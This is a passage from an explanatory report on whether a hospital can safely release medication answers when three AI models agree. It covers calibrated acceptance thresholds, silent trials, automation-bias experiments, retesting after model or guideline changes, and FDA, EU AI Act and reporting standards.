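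The calculation matters because a threshold that just meets the target on the labelled questions will often miss it on new ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared thresholds chosen with and without an upper limit, using a target of at most 20% errors. The error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 53% of cases without the limit and in 1 of 210 with it.

### How many labels does the guarantee take?

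Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how many answers a site could accept without review after labelling some of its own questions. They tested five openly available models on questions about scans and other medical images. The scores measured each model's confidence, not agreement between models, and the table shows results when up to 20% of accepted answers may be wrong. For the third column, they used all the labels to set the threshold for a confidence program trained on everyday photographs. For the last column, they used half the labels to retrain that program on medical images.

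| Questions | Local labels | Answers accepted, threshold only | Answers accepted, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology images) | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

With 250 labels or fewer, no threshold qualified for the five models together. At a 10% error rate, none qualified for the five with any number of labels in the main comparison. At a 5% error rate, none qualified even for a single model.

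These figures combine strong and weak models, and even the best model was right on only 72% of the SLAKE questions. After retraining, that model used alone could have 70% of its answers accepted at the 20% limit. A current leading model would probably do much better on medication questions. But the results show that a guarantee requires rejecting many answers when the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, and a hospital would want a limit far below 20%.

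Labelled questions are sometimes more useful for setting the threshold for accepting answers than for retraining. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, 48.7% of one model's answers could be accepted when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for retraining. A small hospital might do better to use all its labels for the threshold.

The study also shows that treating related answers as separate evidence can push errors above the set limit. Five models answered each question, and their errors overlapped. With one confidence measure, counting all five answers as independent raised the share accepted on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the error rate on new questions exceeded the 20% limit. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted a unanimous answer from three models as three successes instead of one.

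The guarantee holds only if future questions are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. SLAKE has about 12 questions for each image, so a threshold tested on new questions about familiar images might not work as well on new images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each image as a single data point, the 37.6% in the table fell to 30.6%, and the 6.8% fell to zero. The hospital should likewise group its questions by patient.

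### A silent trial

Once the panel has passed a test on past questions, the hospital can run it on live ones without showing anyone the answers. The pharmacists still answer every question, so the trial puts no patient at risk. The trial can reveal practical problems that the earlier test would miss, such as a program that sends the models last month's kidney results.

The trial also keeps the pharmacists' answers independent of the models'. But the pharmacists' everyday answers can be wrong, so a second pharmacist should check a random sample of them, including cases where the first pharmacist and the panel agree.

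At 18 unanimous answers a day, the hospital would have 299 in 17 days and 773 in about six weeks. Collecting the 2,995 needed for the limit on serious errors would take five and a half months. Only about one unanimous answer a day would be about children, so collecting 299 of those would take 11 months. The hospital could start releasing answers about common drugs for adults while the silent trial continues for everyone else.

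### Does displayed agreement make people check less?

No pharmacist will review the released answers. The doctor or nurse who asked might still notice a strange dose, but may check less carefully if the screen shows that three models agree. An offline test can't detect this, because it measures the models' errors but not how many of those errors people catch.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing separate AI assessments affected 240 people judging whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the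 combined verdict was right.

When the assessments agreed, showing them made people less likely to reject wrong verdicts (25.0%, down from 37.5%) and more likely to accept right ones (80.0%, up from 70.8%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, so people didn't treat disagreement as a warning. The experiment used only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

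Showing the agreement still made people's final decisions slightly more accurate, because the AI was right more often than they were and they followed it more. The display would therefore have looked like a success in a trial that measured only overall accuracy. The hospital needs to measure how often staff reject wrong answers separately from how often they accept right ones, because staff are the last chance to stop an error that all three models made.

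*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of separate AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed daters wanted to meet again, first alone and then after seeing the advice. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong.

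| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A much larger share of people kept their right answer when one adviser dissented. The questions may explain some of the difference, since cases that mislead all three advisers could also leave people less sure of their own answer. Following a unanimous panel was also more reasonable here than in the car experiment, because unanimous panels were right more often. Panels of three didn't clearly make people rely on AI more than a single adviser did, so the danger seems to come from unanimity rather than the number of advisers.

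Neither experiment involved medical staff. The mammogram experiment shows that doctors can defer to a single AI, and *Black Box Warning*, a review, cites a study in which faulty software alerts increased prescribing errors. But experiments with planted mistakes may exaggerate the problem. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not they had a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that they didn't simply copy it, though it doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

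Information from a panel can also make doctors more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from three models of different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other doctors. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, but it suggests that a panel can help when it shows people which cases need closer checking.

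Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict. Under this approach, the hospital would release unanimous answers without mentioning the agreement. Staff would probably soon learn that an answer without a pharmacist's name means the models agreed, so the agreement might still influence them.

The hospital can test this with simulated questions, including some to which all three models gave the same wrong answer. It would randomly assign staff to see the answer alone or with a note that three models agree, and record whether they open the drug label, recalculate the dose or reject the answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the car experiment, it would need about 210 responses to wrong answers in each group, each from a different person. It would need more responses if people answered several questions each.

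### When to test again

A test result applies only to the panel, prompts and group of patients tested. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that if the equipment, patients or style of questions changes, a site must label new cases and set its threshold again. Three events should trigger a new test at the hospital.

The most frequent change will be a model update. Even an update that makes one model more accurate could make its errors more like those of the other two. The hospital can rerun its stored questions, and the pharmacists need to look only at the answers that changed. If someone has used those questions to improve the prompts, the hospital needs new questions.

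A new guideline is more urgent because all three models may keep giving the old advice. The hospital should stop releasing answers on that topic the day the guideline comes out, then update the reference answers and test the panel on questions the change affects. Rerunning the old questions with the old answer key would make outdated advice look correct.

The hospital must also test again when its patients change, for example when it opens a children's ward or takes over a cancer clinic.

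Regular checks of released answers can catch problems that nobody expected, but they work slowly. Suppose the pharmacists check a random 10% of released answers, or about two a day, and the error rate suddenly rises to 5%. They would need to check 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That would take about a month, during which the hospital would release about 30 wrong answers. A known change should therefore trigger a test immediately.

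### What rules and standards ask for

In the United States, the hospital's plan conflicts with a condition for exempting some medical software from regulation as a device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions can qualify for this exemption if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion, which requires that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

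A screen that shows only an answer and the words "three models agree" would probably fail this criterion, because agreement isn't a basis that a nurse can review. A screen that also linked to the drug label and showed the steps of the calculation would come closer to passing. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, and both could count against software that sends answers straight to a ward. None of the four criteria mentions agreement between models, and the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option, so it is unclear whether a company could offer unanimous models as evidence.

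The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that mark students or screen job applicants. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as marking and hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and human oversight, and providers must help the people overseeing a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act has no rule on whether agreement between models counts as evidence of accuracy. Its closest rule requires agreement between people. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

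CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, asks researchers to state which version of the system they tested, how people and the AI worked together, and how they analysed its errors. If the hospital followed it when reporting its trial, readers would have much of what they need to judge the panel. But the guideline has no item on errors that several models share, so the hospital would have to add the rate of those errors itself.

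The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, treat consistency between scorers as evidence of reliability and call for separate evidence that a score is valid for each intended use. By that standard, a university would have to show that a mark reflects what the student knows, not just that three models gave it. If it then used the marks for another purpose, such as deciding who may enter a degree course, it would need evidence that they are valid for that purpose too.
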